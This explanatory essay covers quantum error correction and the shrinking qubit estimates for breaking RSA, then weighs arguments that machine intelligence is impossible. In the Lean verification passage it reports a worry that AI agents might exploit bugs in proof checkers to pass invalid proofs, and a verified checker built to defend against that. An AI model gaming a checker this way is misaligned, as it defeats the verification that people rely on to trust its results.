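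Neither ITER nor SPARC will generate electricity, and a power station will also have to make its own tritium, which nobody has yet tried at full scale. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and hardly any exists in nature. A reactor producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of it a year, more than the world's civilian stock. The station would surround its plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons will escape or hit something else. Designers plan to make up the loss with materials such as beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one hits them. The reactor can fuel itself only if it makes more than one tritium nucleus for each one it burns. The calculated figure is slightly above one, but nobody has yet measured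 it in a working reactor.

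## Quantum computers

The builders of a quantum computer have to protect it from outside disturbances, and in the mid-1990s several good physicists thought no one would ever manage it.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a combination of the two, written as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the combination. A group of n qubits has a number like a or b for each of the 2^n strings of n bits, and a quantum algorithm manipulates these numbers so that the ones for wrong answers cancel out. Noise, meaning any unwanted disturbance, spoils the cancellation. A stray field or a badly timed laser pulse can flip a qubit from 0 to 1. It can also reverse the sign of b, an error called a phase flip, which has no equivalent in ordinary bits.

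In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a large number far faster than any known method. The widely used RSA encryption system is secure only because factoring is hard, so Shor's result gave governments and companies a reason to ask whether anyone could build such a machine.

### The objections of the 1990s

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, objected that small errors in a quantum computer would add up. An ordinary computer restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step. A qubit has no standard values to return to, because a slightly wrong combination of 0 and 1 is as valid as the right one. If each operation turns a qubit 0.1 degrees too far, on a scale where 180 degrees takes 0 to 1, then after 1,800 operations a qubit that should be 0 is 1.

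In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (1994), William Unruh of the University of British Columbia examined how heat limits quantum computation. He found that weakening a computer's contact with its surroundings allows a proportionally longer computation only if the computation finishes within the thermal time scale, ħ/(k_B T), which is less than a nanosecond at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. For longer computations, weakening the contact helps very little.

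Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who did some of the most delicate experiments of the time on single atoms and photons, argued in *Physics Today* in 1996 that useful computations needed far more operations than any experiment could complete before its quantum state decayed. They also doubted that experimenters could make error correction work for more than a few operations.

All three objections were right about a machine that does not correct its errors. If each operation fails with probability p, the chance of completing N operations without a fault is (1 − p)^N, a formula that critics have since applied to language models. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that one run of a modern factoring algorithm on a 2048-bit RSA number takes about 760 million Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that do most of the arithmetic.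 An uncorrected machine would need a fault rate of about one in a billion operations to have an even chance of finishing. Good machines achieve roughly one in a thousand, and at that rate the chance of finishing is about 1 in 10^330,000.

### Correcting a qubit without measuring it

Engineers protect an ordinary bit from errors by storing copies and taking a majority vote. Under quantum mechanics, a qubit in an unknown state cannot be copied, and measuring it to take the vote would destroy that state. Shor and others found a way around both problems in 1995.

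The simplest code spreads one qubit over three, as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The machine then checks whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree, without measuring any qubit by itself. If only the first pair disagrees, the first qubit has flipped. If only the last pair disagrees, the third has flipped, and if both pairs disagree, the middle one has. The results are the same for 000 and 111, so they give no information about a and b, and the machine can flip the faulty qubit back.

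This also answers Landauer's objection. A qubit that has turned 0.1 degrees too far is in a combination of "no error" and "flipped", almost entirely the first. The check forces it into one or the other. About once in 1.3 million checks, the result is a complete flip, which the machine corrects. Otherwise the error disappears. A similar set of checks catches phase flips, and Shor's first full code handled both kinds of error with nine qubits.

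### The threshold theorem

The checks are themselves quantum operations, so they introduce errors of their own. A larger code corrects more errors but has more parts that can fail. By 1996 several groups had worked out when the correction wins. A simple version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Design the checks so that a single fault anywhere causes at most one error in each block of qubits. The next round of checks can remove one error, so a block fails only if two faults happen close together.
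2. If C different pairs of faults can ruin a block, and each part fails with probability p, the block fails with probability of about Cp².
3. This is an improvement on p if p is less than 1/C. That value is the threshold, p_th.
4. Now build a second layer of code, using the protected blocks as its qubits. Its failure rate is C(Cp²)², and after k layers the rate is p_th × (p/p_th)^(2^k).
5. Each layer multiplies the number of qubits by a fixed amount, but it doubles the exponent.

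With a threshold of 1 per cent and a physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, the failure rate falls to 10^-4 after one layer of error correction, 10^-6 after two, 10^-10 after three and 10^-18 after four. A machine whose error rate is below the threshold can therefore run a computation of any length, and the number of extra qubits it needs grows slowly with that length. *What is our Mundus Computationalis?* reports, in its introduction to Kalai and Harrow, that Unruh withdrew his objection once theorists had established this result.

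The theorem depends on several assumptions about the machine:

- The error rate stays below the threshold however large the machine becomes.
- Faults are independent, or any correlations between them die away quickly with distance and time.
- The machine can work on many qubits at once, because idle qubits decay too.
- It has a steady supply of fresh qubits for the checks.
- An ordinary computer can work out the corrections quickly and reliably.

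The theorem shows that large quantum computers are possible in principle if real noise satisfies these conditions. Quantum mechanics does not guarantee that it will. The philosopher Amit Hagar made this point in a comment on *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a July 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hagar said the noise condition is an assumption about hardware and has to be checked at each scale.

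### What a good qubit costs

Most designs now use one large code instead of layers. Engineers describe its size by its distance, d. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d + 1)/2 to defeat it. The error rate of the protected "logical" qubit is therefore roughly

logical error rate = A × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

For the surface code, the most studied design, A is about 0.1 and the threshold is about 1 per cent. With a physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, p/p_th is one-tenth. At distance 3, the exponent is 2 and the logical error rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000 per cycle of checks. At distance 5 it is one in 10,000, and each further increase of two in the distance divides it by ten.

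The factoring run described above would use about 1,400 logical qubits for eight hours at a million cycles a second. An error could occur in any qubit on any cycle, which makes 4 × 10^13 opportunities for failure, so the logical error rate has to be about 10^-14 per qubit per cycle. A surface-code block of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, and the table gives the block size needed to reach this rate.

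| Physical error rate | p/p_th | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 13 | 337 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 25 | 1,249 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 87 | 15,137 |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 569 | 647,521 |
| 1% or more | 1 or more | No distance is enough | – |

The number of qubits needed for error correction depends most on p/p_th, the ratio of the physical error rate to the threshold. Close to the threshold, a small improvement in the hardware saves an enormous number of qubits, while far below it the savings are modest. An experimenter who has only just crossed the threshold has shown that error correction works but is still far from a practical machine.

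### Factoring one number, from 20 million qubits to 52,000

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a period. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. Dividing them by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the pattern repeats, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15. For a 2048-bit number (617 digits), the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for all the exponents in one combined state and uses interference to pick out the period.

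Because the task never changes, it is a good way to follow the calculated difficulty of quantum computing.

| Date | Physical qubits | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | – |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Algorithm and denser storage |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Error-correcting code |
| November 2026 | 51,703 | 13.5 hours | Type of qubit and algorithm |

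Craig Gidney of Google produced the 2019 figure with Martin Ekerå, and later cut it twentyfold in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* without assuming better hardware. Both designs use a square grid of qubits connected only to their neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a million cycles a second. Most people in the field had assumed that arithmetic with an n-bit number needs at least n logical qubits. In 2024 three French researchers found an algorithm that needs fewer. It does the arithmetic separately for many small primes, reusing the same qubits, and works out only a small part of the result. It needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced more than a hundredfold.

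The new algorithm reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. At 1,249 physical qubits each, these would still require 1.7 million physical qubits. Gidney got below a million by packing idle qubits more densely and giving less space to "magic states", specially prepared qubits that are used up by Toffoli gates. The tradeoff is that the computation takes days instead of hours.

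*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same error rate and speed but replaces the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such code that holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, not counting the qubits that check for errors. A surface code of about the same distance needs 625 for a single logical qubit.

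However, the checks have to connect qubits that are not neighbours. Webster and colleagues point out that the connections need only reach across one block, whose size is fixed. Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements*, reply that many leading types of machine lack such connections and that their makers do not plan to add them. Using only grid connections that experimenters have demonstrated, they estimate a requirement of 381,000 qubits and 9.2 days.

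The November figure comes from Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. They noticed that the calculations for different primes repeatedly use the same piece of the exponent to look up table entries, so one lookup can serve many primes. On Gidney's grid, their fastest circuit would need 3.2 million qubits and 16 hours. It would need only 51,703 qubits on a machine proposed by the French company Alice & Bob, which uses "cat qubits" that store 0 and 1 in two opposite oscillations of a microwave field. Adding energy to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only a little more common, so the error-correcting code can concentrate on phase flips.

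The design by Pappalardo and colleagues at Alice & Bob assumes cat qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured. It would factor the number in 3.14 days with 22,593 qubits, so Sharma and Lau are using extra qubits to factor it faster. If a bit flip happened about once an hour, Pappalardo's design would need 45,000 qubits.

Cain and colleagues give a lower estimate than 51,703, at 11,000 to 14,000 neutral atoms held by lasers, but Mundada and colleagues put the running time at about 120 years. With 102,000 atoms, Cain and colleagues think the computation could take 97 days.

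Gidney's reduction is the most informative of these because he lowered the requirement for hardware that people were already building. The later figures depend partly on connections or qubits that are harder to make, so some of the difficulty has moved from the number of qubits to their quality. All these figures are upper bounds, and the sudden end of the n-qubit rule is a reason not to treat any of them as a minimum.

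Nobody has built a machine close to this size. According to Cain and colleagues, the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred qubits in early 2026. Experimenters had trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but had not computed with them.

Published estimates may also stop being a reliable guide. Aaronson warned in December 2025, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, that people who make such detailed estimates will at some point stop publishing them, just as Frisch and Peierls kept their memorandum on the uranium bomb secret in 1940.

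### Kalai's case against quantum computers

The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but thinks large quantum computers are impossible. He has worked on the question since 2005 and has two separate arguments for this view.

Two qubits are entangled if neither has a definite state of its own. Kalai conjectures that noise in entangled qubits is correlated, meaning that their errors tend to happen together. An error-correcting code works by entangling many qubits, so if he is right, errors in a large block would come in bursts that hit a substantial share of its qubits at once.

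Errors that strike many qubits at once would defeat error correction, even if the average error rate were low. Suppose each qubit suffers an error in 0.1 per cent of cycles. If the errors are independent, a large block almost never has enough of them at once to fail. But the average error rate is the same if half the qubits in the block fail together once every 500 cycles. No code can repair that much damage, so the logical error rate would stay at around one in 500 however large the block was.

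Shor objected that such noise would have to depend on which code the machine was using, an idea that attributes "both more intelligence and more malice to the universe" than he could believe. Kalai answered that each code may need a machine built specially for it, so the noise would depend on the code because it depends on the machine. The physicist Aram Harrow, who debated Kalai in 2012, replied that Kalai could not name any microscopic process that would produce these errors. He added that the conjectures refer to the state the operator intended, and a law of physics is unlikely to depend on anyone's intentions. Harrow's complaint still stands, and in April 2026 Kalai himself described the conjectures as "fairly speculative" in an interview with Yuval Boger, an executive at the quantum-computing company QuEra.

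Kalai's other argument assumes only ordinary, independent noise. In 2014 he and the computer scientist Guy Kindler analysed a restricted kind of quantum device. They split its output into components by the number of particles involved, much as a sound can be split into frequencies. Noise weakens each component exponentially with the number of particles it involves. If each particle keeps 95 per cent of the signal, a component involving two particles keeps 90 per cent, and one involving 100 keeps 0.6 per cent. Only the components involving few particles survive, and an ordinary computer can calculate those easily.

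Kalai concludes that small noisy quantum devices are too weak to outperform ordinary computers at anything. Good error correction requires even less noise than outperforming ordinary computers, so he thinks that such devices will never achieve it. This is his more interesting argument, because it would apply to every kind of hardware. But his calculation assumes a given level of noise and does not show that engineers cannot lower it. Kalai infers that they cannot from the theory of computing, and he told Quanta Magazine in *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2018) that reasoning from that theory to engineering was unusual and "perhaps even strange".

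To his credit, Kalai has made predictions that experiments could prove wrong. In 2012 he wrote that noise would have to fall at least a thousandfold even to approach the threshold. In 2018 he expected noise to remain much too high for error correction, and thought experiments with 10 to 20 qubits would be enough to test his theory. He told Boger that efforts to reduce errors "will hit a wall" before quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones.

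Google announced in 2019 that its quantum computer had drawn random samples that no ordinary computer could produce in a reasonable time. Kalai agrees that this would refute his theory if it were true. He and his colleagues have examined the data in several papers, and he regards the result as inconclusive. He said in April that error-correction experiments were "not strong enough so far to refute my theory", though he was following them carefully.

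### Aaronson's replies

Aaronson thinks the experiments have moved well past Google's 2019 result. He thinks that in about 2024 sampling experiments went beyond what existing ordinary computers can easily simulate, and that those by the company Quantinuum had so few errors that it was hardly fair to call them noisy. He concedes that checking such samples directly seems to be as hard as faking them, so he puts more weight on recent physics simulations by Google and Quantinuum, whose answers other people can test. Hagar's paper dismissed nearly all such demonstrations but accepted one of Google's as a clear exception.

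Aaronson also replies more generally that if no one can ever build a scalable quantum computer, there must be an efficient way to simulate every realistic quantum system on an ordinary computer, and the sceptics should say what it is. He would find the failure of quantum computing "shocking and revolutionary", because it would reveal some new principle of physics.

This demand is fair to make of Kalai, who claims to have found a limit in principle. It is less persuasive against someone who thinks only that the engineering will be too hard, since nature could be difficult to simulate and still too difficult to control. Kalai suggested in a comment on Aaronson's post that supporters should show that good error correction is within reach, and that sceptics should show that the obstacles come from physics and not just from present technology. This is the right way to divide the burden of proof,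 and neither side has fully met its share.

### The evidence from error correction

Supporters of quantum computers emphasised the progress made in the last two years. Aaronson reported at the end of 2025 that several types of machine could perform two-qubit operations with an error rate below 0.1 per cent. According to Cain and colleagues, neutral-atom machines have run at half the threshold error rate. In September 2026 Potter reported an error rate of 4.6 × 10^-5 per logical qubit per cycle on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*.

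The strongest result came a month later from the same machine. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit in blocks of three sizes and put each block through 20 cycles of checks, thousands of times.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Logical error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
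| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^-6 |

The error rate fell by a factor of about 12 for each increase of two in the distance, as the formula predicts for a machine at one-twelfth of the threshold. Only three failures occurred at distance 7, so the error rate there could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The researchers also looked for correlations between the results of different checks and found significant ones only within the same cycle or between neighbouring cycles.

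These results count against Kalai's predictions. Noise has not stayed far above the threshold, and error correction works on many more than 20 qubits. The bursts in the example above, which would ruin one cycle in 500, would have made the logical error rate level off at 2 × 10^-3. The measured rate is 400 times lower and was still falling at the largest size tested. The results also count against Haroche and Raimond's doubts about error correction.

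But the experiment was still much easier than factoring. The team worked out the corrections after the runs had finished, although some of their methods were fast enough to keep up with the runs. They tested a class of logical operations called Clifford gates, with an error rate of 7 × 10^-5 at distance 5, but Clifford gates alone cannot run Shor's algorithm. Factoring needs a logical error rate of about 10^-14, 500 million times lower than the best rate in this experiment. Nobody knows whether the factor of 12 will hold, but if it held up to distance 23, a block of that distance would reach the required rate with about 800 physical qubits.

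Gidney, who expects quantum computers to work, explained in a comment on Aaronson's December 2025 post how ordinary failures can hide a floor on the error rate. Google had tested a simple code that protects against only one kind of error, and its error rate stopped improving at about 10^-6. The team attributed this floor to rare bursts of errors from high-energy events such as cosmic rays. A change in the chip's design lowered the floor to 10^-10. Google's full code had an error rate of about 10^-3 at the time, so ordinary failures would have hidden even the original floor. Quantinuum's three failures in 29,000 runs could also hide a floor at 10^-6.

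Correlated errors are therefore real, as Kalai says, but this kind had an identifiable cause, and engineers greatly reduced the errors. Kalai would be proved right only if the logical error rate stopped falling at a similar level in several kinds of hardware, not just in one machine, and stayed there after engineers had dealt with every cause they could find.

Gidney will consider the sceptics beaten when somebody demonstrates an error rate of about 10^-12 per logical Clifford gate. Ordinary failures would then be so rare that unexpected ones would be obvious without statistical argument. He gives this a better than 90 per cent chance before 2030. A machine that performs a million operations a second would take 12 days to perform 10^12. At five milliseconds per operation, a more realistic speed for trapped ions, a single logical qubit would need over 150 years, so slower machines will have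 to test many logical qubits in parallel.

Factoring a 2048-bit RSA number on a quantum computer would convince even people who distrust the error statistics that a large machine can be built, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors.

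## Arguments that machine intelligence cannot be built

Gil Kalai thinks a general principle rules out large quantum computers, whatever their hardware. Other scholars have made similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. Most of the disagreement is over whether their arguments apply to the machine people want to build.

### Search explodes

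In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed its slow progress on the "combinatorial explosion". A program looking for a proof has several choices at each step, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains that a blind search for a proof of D steps, with b choices at each step, takes a time of roughly b^D. With ten choices per step, a 50-step proof is one of 10^50 sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill thought the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

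Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, quote this remark and give the argument a more exact form:

1. Settling open questions is a central goal of mathematics. The right measure of its difficulty is the difficulty of a general problem, which is to decide whether any given statement follows from the accepted axioms.
2. Computing theory classes that general problem as extremely hard.
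3. No computer that people can build and use will solve arbitrary cases of a problem that hard.
4. AI will therefore not make it much easier to settle open questions.

The second premise relies on undisputed theorems. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A program can check possible proofs one by one and stop when it finds one that works, but if the statement has no proof, the program runs forever.

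This result does not apply to some restricted kinds of mathematics, but their problems can still take too many steps to solve in practice. A program can always determine eventually whether a statement about whole numbers is true if the statement uses addition but not multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of n symbols, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take more than 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308.

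Even the logic of "and", "or" and "not" leads to NP-complete problems. A fast method for any of these would give a fast method for a huge family of other problems, but nobody has found one. Most computer scientists think none exists, though according to *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) the question is still open.

Computers had settled a few open mathematical questions by 2024, and Dean and Naibo examined three of them. One was whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured in two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In 2016 a program showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards, and its proof fills more than 200 terabytes. In another, a system called FunSearch used a language model to write programs that built large sets of points with a special property, and it broke a record after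 about 2.5 million rounds.

Dean and Naibo found that in each of these successes, computers generated and tested candidates by brute force, and a single example was enough to settle the question. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, is however equivalent to a claim about every whole number, so a search could refute it by finding an exception but could never prove it by checking cases. Dean and Naibo named it, along with the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as a typical major open question, and thought that the day when automated methods settled such a problem "may still be a long way off".

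Machines helped settle both problems in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down and give infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November. On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

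Four days later OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the usual method takes about n³ operations, and the exponent measures how slowly that number can grow with the best possible method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this result contradicts the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

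The Riemann proof is too long to have been found by brute force. It takes up 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even with only two choices per line, a blind search would have faced about 10^5,100,000 possibilities. The proof extends a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, a kind of borrowing that Dean and Naibo had described as typical of how people settle great questions. Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the argument, so the machine did not work alone.

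The matrix result did not come from finding a single example either, because no single example could establish a lower bound on every procedure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核*, reports that OpenAI's manuscript gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for any arithmetic procedure that multiplies matrices, not counting multiplication by fixed numbers.

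The theorems about all statements are still correct. No program will settle every mathematical question, and some short statements have proofs too long for anyone to write down. The first premise is wrong because the difficulty of the whole infinite collection of statements does not determine the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask.

Dean and Naibo pointed out that a hard problem can have easy special cases. For example, a number of the form 2^m − 1 is much easier to test for primality than an arbitrary number. They also conceded that their argument would lose its relevance if the questions people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. At least some of the most famous of these questions have turned out to be much easier.

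Nobody can yet say exactly why people manage to prove as much mathematics as they do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* accepts two explanations: people may find only the proofs that are easy to find, and there may be clever ways to prove the statements that arise in practice. OpenAI's results suggest that most research questions are still hard for a machine. According to 凤凰网, the company gave its model about 4,000 such questions and has published 730 manuscripts in 375 series. If each series settles one question, the model settled fewer than one in ten.

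Dean and Naibo expected mathematics to stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people. If they are right, this difficulty is no reason to think machines will never match people.

### Learning from human examples is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and has examples of situations paired with what people did in them. The engineer must find a program, within a given length limit, that chooses suitable responses slightly more often than chance. If five out of 100 possible responses are suitable, for example, the program must succeed slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argued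 that if this idealised task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, describes the two problems and the link between them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

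1. Take a source of strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, so hardly anyone expects a fast method for it.
3. Suppose that the engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviour".
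4. If a short program predicts the labels, the method will find one that beats guessing. If there is no such program, it cannot. Testing what it finds on fresh strings shows which is the case.
5. The engineer's method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy objects to the third step. The engineer's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn from human examples and fail on these strings and labels. The proof therefore applies only to a method that can learn from every source of examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple rules cannot be learned in this sense.

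Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Replacing "situation" and "behaviour" with "photograph" and "label" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

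Van Rooij and colleagues require only that a computer can efficiently draw samples from the source of examples. Van Rooij has treated this requirement as significant, but Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little. A source that scrambles each situation with a cryptographic function meets the requirement, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like such a function.

A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including a scrambling one, so human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. But people do such calculations with pencil and paper, and a learner that sees the written steps has a much easier task. If the examples show only the scrambled results, a person could not infer the rule either, so a machine could fail this test and still be as capable as a human.

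Van Rooij and colleagues presented their theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty. That would be correct if their assumptions only made the engineer's job easier. Ideal data and a low standard of success do make it easier, but requiring success on every source makes it harder. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with them that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

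The success of language models is some evidence that human behaviour is learnable. After training mostly on human text, they respond suitably to a huge range of written situations, far more often than chance. They would not have worked at all if human behaviour were as patternless as the worst case in the theorem's proof. No finite success can refute the theorem, however, because it concerns how difficulty grows as situations get larger.

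A learner for human behaviour can also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. The 2012 network's structure suited it to pictures, where an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Nobody knows whether any bias would make all of human behaviour learnable, and van Rooij's theorem cannot settle this because it leaves out what human behaviour is like.

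### Errors compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made a simpler argument against the usual kind of language model. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

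Yann LeCun has argued that if each token an autoregressive language model produces has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun thinks other designs could reach human-level intelligence, so his argument is only against autoregressive models.

The formula is the same as the one for an uncorrected quantum computer, and error correction changes the result here too. Suppose that a checker catches a share c of the faulty steps and the model redoes each one until it passes. The chance that a step is wrong but passes is then

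e(1 − c) ÷ (1 − ec)

| Share of errors caught | Chance that an accepted step is wrong | Chance of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 1 in 991 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 in 9,901 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 99,001 | 99% |

The model is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. It makes about 1 per cent more attempts, because it repeats only the steps that fail the check. The chance of success over a long task therefore depends at least as much on c, the share of errors caught, as on e.

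The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely at every step of every task. Suppose a model gets one step in ten wrong on a tenth of its tasks, and one in 100,000 on the rest. Its average error rate is still about 1 per cent, but it completes 89 per cent of its 1,000-step tasks without a mistake. An average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many long tasks a model can finish.

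The Riemann proof shows that a machine that makes errors can still produce a very long correct proof if those errors are corrected. At one error per 100 lines, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right without correction would be about 1 in 10^74,000. An even chance would require fewer than one error in about 25 million lines. Claude did not need to be that reliable, because Lean rejects faulty steps and Claude can then replace them.

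The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran several independent checkers on the finished proof and certified both the statement and the proof a day after its release. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files passed.

A checker can catch a writer's mistakes only if it does not share them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean users have long run important proofs through several checkers, hoping that a bug in one will be absent from the others. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

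Most work has no checker as good as the proof checker Lean. A model that reviews its own essay may miss the same error twice and then continue from text that contains it. LeCun's argument is strongest in cases like this. Even in mathematics, OpenAI had put only about 42 per cent of its collection's main results into a form that a computer can check, according to 凤凰网.

Even so, engineers can measure and improve both e and c, so LeCun's formula calculates how difficult the problem is. It would set a limit on what can be built only if no check could ever catch the errors.

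### Minds cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim. They argued in a 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend this against their critics. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
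2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such a system keeps changing its own behaviour and has no fixed set of possible states.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

The idea of ergodicity makes the third step precise. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so a long enough record of the past is a fair sample of the future. A gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance is not ergodic. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with $100 has about 50 cents, while the average is about $13,000 because a few lucky players hold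 nearly all the money.

A machine that learns from data relies on the future resembling that data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so situations will always arise that the training data did not represent, and good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

They are right that there is no guarantee, but this does not make success impossible. Their example shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, because two multiplications and a coin toss describe the gamble completely. They acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone is therefore not enough to support their conclusion. They also need the claim that human life has no usable underlying regularities as it changes, and they support this by appealing to the complexity of living things rather than by proving a theorem.

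Critics have replied that a brain is a physical system, that physical laws are computable and that a computer could therefore simulate a brain. The second step is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, together with their surroundings, and nobody could ever measure these.
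- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment.

The first answer is fair. The second is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it shows that this would be difficult, not that it is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that a system may be simulable in principle even if nobody can obtain the model in practice, which is a weaker claim than mathematical impossibility. The third answer misses the point, because every person is also just one history of one brain. A simulation that responded to its surroundings as that person does would have the person's intelligence, even if it could not forecast anything.

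An intelligent machine could also be built without copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith treat building one as if it required a complete model of human intelligence. The Wright brothers had no complete model of a bird, but they understood lift and control well enough to design a machine that would fly.

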